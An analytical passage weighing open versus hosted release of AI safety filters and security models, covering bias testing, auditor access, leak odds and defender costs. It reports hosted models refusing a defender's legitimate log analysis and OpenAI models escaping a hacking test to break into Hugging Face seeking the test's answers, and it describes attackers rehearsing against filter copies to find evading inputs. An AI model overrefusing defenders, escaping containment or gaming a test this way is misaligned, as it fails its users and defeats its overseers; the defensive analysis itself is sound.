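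Testers don't need a filter's weights to check it for bias, meaning whether it flags one group's harmless messages more often than another's. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages in one dialect and 4% in another. With about 1,140 messages in each dialect, a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AISI paid at most 0.05 cents a query, and at that price the whole test would cost a little over a dollar. Collecting suitable messages would take far more effort than running them through the filter.

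The provider of a hosted model has the best data on the overall rate of false alarms because it sees the real traffic. It may need a lot of that data to detect a change. When Anthropic measured its classifiers on 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. A company with an open filter can measure the false alarm rate on its own messages without showing them to anyone. That is probably the rate it cares about most, though it may not hold for other companies.

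Unannounced changes are a problem only with models that somebody else controls. A user of an open filter can check whether the file matches the original. Outsiders can monitor a hosted filter by sending the same inputs every week. If an update changed 1% of verdicts, 300 inputs would have a 95% chance of including at least one whose verdict changed (1 − 0.99^300). But Li and colleagues found that some hosted models give different answers even without an update, so a small update could easily go unnoticed. A provider could largely solve this by numbering every version and keeping old versions available to researchers, without publishing any weights.

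### Giving only selected auditors the weights

If a provider gave auditors the weights without publishing them, it would in theory stay in the best cell of Anderson's table, where testers can see inside the model but attackers can't. Auditors could run gradient searches, look for backdoors and compare versions. The institutes' work with Anthropic is the nearest existing case, but the access Anthropic lists includes scores, prototypes and documents, not the classifiers' weights, so it supports close cooperation more than full white-box access.

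A small group of auditors could probably provide most of the benefit in finding misses. Searches now depend more on computing and good methods than on large numbers of people, and a provider can repair a hosted model as soon as auditors report a flaw. Given Anderson's point about second testers, the group would need people with different approaches, and its membership would have to change from time to time. He also notes that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who attack a product for glory or to compete with it. A bounty can provide some of that adversarial motivation, and Anthropic found that public bounties and expert teams turned up different kinds of problems.

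Each additional auditor that holds a copy of the weights could also leak them. If 20 organisations each held a copy and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). The provider can reduce this risk by letting auditors run their tests on its own machines instead of giving them copies. But the provider can then see what they are testing, which may discourage them from running tests it would not want.

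Giving auditors access is a weaker substitute for publishing the model when the purpose is to check the provider. Anthropic describes its arrangement with the two institutes as voluntary, and under such an arrangement the provider can usually decide who gets access, when access ends and how much the public hears. Young could compare ten open guards and publish the unflattering results because no developer could refuse. Buyers of a hosted filter would have similar assurance only if auditors had the right to publish their findings without the provider's approval, after a delay for repairs, and to test again after each major change.

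## What defenders gain and lose under each form of release

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company whose site distributes Prompt Guard and many other open models. Its staff had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models behind commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company.

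*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the hosted models, which refused a large part of the work, as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models. They had escaped from a test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, so the attacking models had fewer restrictions than the ones the defenders first tried.

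The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that no provider can restrict, at least for analysis, but it is almost no evidence about rehearsal. GLM-5.2 read the record of an attack that had already happened, so the intruder had no verdict to change, and the intruder couldn't know which model the staff would use. The staff could also have tried another model if GLM-5.2 had misread part of the log, whereas a screening filter has only one chance to catch an attack.

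Hugging Face also had an AI system watching for intrusions, which raised the alarm. Nothing suggests that the intruder had practised against it. Even so, SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the early probing produced only signals that were each too weak to be escalated to a person.

Attackers may also be able to rehearse against analysis. The intruder left behind benchmark code that the staff couldn't tell from real malware, though nobody had meant to mislead them. An attacker could leave misleading material on purpose, and if most companies kept the same open model ready for emergencies, the attacker could test the material on that model first.

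### Refusals, confidentiality, price and speed

Some providers relax their safeguards for security staff they have vetted. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion, and SANS says almost all defenders are outside such programmes. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, advises companies to test an open model before they need one and not to count on an exception from a provider. Hugging Face gives similar advice but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

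Using an open model doesn't necessarily mean running it. Many companies sell access to open models through an API, which gives a defender some of the advantages and not others:

| | Closed model, hosted | Open model, hosted by someone else | Open model, own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Provider decides | Host may add its own filters | Only what the model learned in training |
| Who else sees the logs | Provider | Host | Nobody |
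| Withdrawal | Provider can end access | Customer can move to another host | Nobody can withdraw it |
| Price | Per token | Per token, often lower | Hardware, whether busy or idle |
| Adaptation | Whatever the provider allows | Whatever the host allows | Any change, including to the weights |

The low prices of open-weight models apply mostly when defenders use them through the developers' own APIs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a simulated attack of 100 million tokens at about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are the developers' advertised API prices, so a defender who wants either of the two lower prices has to send its logs to Z.ai or DeepSeek.

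Keeping the logs private costs more. The security researcher Joshua Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Even at the $2.74 an hour used earlier for the older H100, eight chips cost about $22 an hour, or nearly $16,000 for a 30-day month. At AISI's rate, the same money would buy about 19 billion Opus tokens, or more than 7,000 a second all month. Few companies have that much to analyse, so most would be paying extra for privacy and independence. Renting the chips only in an emergency would cost about $2,100 for four days, but the company would then have to trust the chips' owner with its logs.

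Filters are much cheaper to run because they are small, and a company can run one next to the application it protects. With a hosted filter, each message has to cross the internet and back, which can take longer than the check itself.

Outages also matter more for screening than for analysis. A hosted filter that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and while it is down, the company using it has to either stop its service or let everything through unchecked. A company that runs the filter on its own servers will have failures too, but it can keep a spare server.

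Access can also end for political reasons. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Fable was evidently available again by July, when Hugging Face tried it, but a company that relied on it for screening would have needed a replacement immediately. AISI considers it a benefit of open models that providers can't change or withdraw them, though this also means that nobody can withdraw an old, weak filter.

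A company with the weights can also train the model on its own traffic. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 messages a day, staff get 1,000 false alarms. Training on the company's harmless messages may prevent many of these alarms. A hosted provider could do the same for a customer, but the customer would have to hand over the messages.

### Whether open defensive models are weaker to begin with

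The best open models trail the best closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched February's Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the previous November's Opus 4.5 at attacking simulated networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened since July.

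The lag in general ability may be shorter. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

None of these figures measures how well a model detects attacks. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and its tasks reward a model for carrying out attacks. Epoch AI explains that the benchmarks in its index, about fifteen in all, mostly measure how well a model can build exploits. A model that is good at writing exploits may still raise too many false alarms when used as a filter.

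Hosted filters don't usually run on the strongest closed models, because those are too slow and expensive to check every message. Anthropic's newest system, for example, starts with a probe that takes little compute. Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones probably matters more for code review and incident analysis, where a company can afford a large model and the work is closer to what the tests measure. Hugging Face found that a model several months behind was good enough for its own investigation.

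An open filter may be weaker than a hosted one because its developer doesn't see the attacks that reach its users. But rehearsal can make a filter's initial quality almost irrelevant. Suppose an open filter misses 2% of attacks and a hosted one misses 4%. The open filter is better against attackers who don't rehearse, but an attacker who tests attacks on a private copy and sends only those that pass can get through much more than 2% of the time.

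### Arguments for and against wide access

The strongest published case for restricting access comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to trusted defenders. Anthropic calls it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 then made similar abilities available to everyone, with safeguards that the researchers consider lax, though they grant that defenders can benefit from it too.

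AISI adds that release is permanent, so it treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. This argument supports delaying release more than restricting it permanently. It also depends on how defenders use the time, since finding 10,000 flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, draws the opposite lesson from the July intrusion. In a statement that OpenAI published, he argues that AI safety requires open collaboration and broad access for every defender. Z.ai makes a similar case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company thinks advanced tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to a few companies. Commercial interest may influence all of these positions, since Hugging Face distributes open models, Z.ai makes them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

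Saxe (July 2026) argued for wide access to both open and closed models in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argued that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers because they outnumber them, have more chips and can check software before releasing it. He therefore wants providers to offer their best closed models widely and watch for abuse. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on models that dedicated teams monitor, especially when open models are only a few months behind.

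Saxe's argument for American open models has more to do with China. If US companies stop releasing them, he expects businesses to run Chinese models that can execute commands on company servers, which he considers a greater danger than the help American open models would give attackers. He had called GLM-5.2 an emergency because attackers could use it without a provider logging their activity. But he thinks nobody can stop such models from spreading, so he wants defenders to adopt AI faster.

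Saxe also pointed out in July that the crisis that supporters of restriction predicted hadn't arrived. That evidence looked weaker by late October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it and not a cyber expert. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a period of expensive, difficult work.

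Lambert still distinguishes finding a flaw from causing harm. He cites an experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. A real attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious page. This is a reasonable point about how much harm to expect, but criminals are already good at getting people to open links.

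### Attackers who use a model and attackers who practise against it

Nearly all of these arguments are about attackers who use a model as a tool. A small filter such as Prompt Guard can't write an exploit, so publishing it gives attackers only a target to practise on. Publishing GLM-5.3 gives them a powerful tool, but a target only if defenders use GLM-5.3 to screen for attacks. The two risks overlap, because a strong open model can also help an attacker write a better search for inputs that get past a filter.

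Only some of the reasons apply to rehearsal. Saxe's point about logs applies well and favours hosted filters, because attackers who practise on them can reveal their methods and targets. AISI's point about permanence also applies.

Anthropic's head start is less useful for filters than for software flaws. A flaw that defenders find and fix early is usually gone for good, but even if a filter's developer spends months before release fixing cases it misses, attackers can find others with little effort. Hugging Face's case for open tools applies to models used for analysis, not to screening filters. Its staff needed an analysis model they could run without permission, and they could have had one even if every screening filter had been closed.

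### Arrangements between open and closed

To rehearse, an attacker needs a copy of the filter or an account that can query it. They then have to search for an input that gets past the filter, and they need some confidence that it will also work on the victim. Developers can make any of these steps harder without having to choose between full publication and an ordinary API.

Limiting hosted access to verified security staff makes accounts harder to get. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for the models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws. That rule is meant to keep attackers from using the models, but applied to a hosted filter it would also hinder rehearsal. The search in the earlier example, which would have used up 6,600 ordinary accounts, would be very hard to run if each account required a vetted organisation.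 The main weakness is stolen logins, because security teams routinely submit malicious material and an attacker's tests would not stand out.

An attacker can also avoid the vetting by testing inputs on a public chatbot that uses the filter, since this doesn't require an account with the filter's provider. Each test still reaches the provider's servers, but mixed in with the chatbot's ordinary traffic.

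If a developer instead gives the weights only to vetted defenders, they can run and adapt the filter privately while attackers have no copy. The main danger is a leak, which is more likely than with a small group of auditors. If each of 200 companies had the same 1% yearly chance of a leak as each auditor in the earlier example, there would be about an 87% chance of at least one leak that year. Keeping that below 10% would require each company's chance to be no more than about 1 in 1,900. A hidden mark in each copy might show who leaked it but wouldn't get it back. After a secret leak, attackers could search the filter while most honest researchers still couldn't, which is the worst combination in Anderson's argument.

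Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A similar delay for a filter would give the developer time to search for inputs that evade it before attackers could do so privately. Attackers could still search once the weights were released, or earlier if a trusted tester leaked them.

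A longer delay could work better if the developer published each version only after its hosted customers had moved to the next. Attackers would then practise on an outdated model, which may help defenders because attacks on one generation of Google's Gemma chat models rarely worked on another. However, successive versions of a filter may be much more alike than those models were. Companies that run the published version would also always be using the same model that attackers can search for weaknesses.

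The remaining option is an open base model that each company fine-tunes privately and runs with its own threshold. Attackers can still get the base model and search for inputs that evade it, but they can be less sure that those inputs will work against a particular company. The protection is limited because such inputs often also evade fine-tuned versions and models with other thresholds. Companies that keep the default settings get no protection from this approach.

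An advantage of private tuning is that a leak exposes only one company's filter. That company can change its threshold the same day and retrain later. Private tuning is probably the most practical of these arrangements for a defender that can't send its traffic to anyone else, because it doesn't need a provider's approval or a secret shared with hundreds of other companies.
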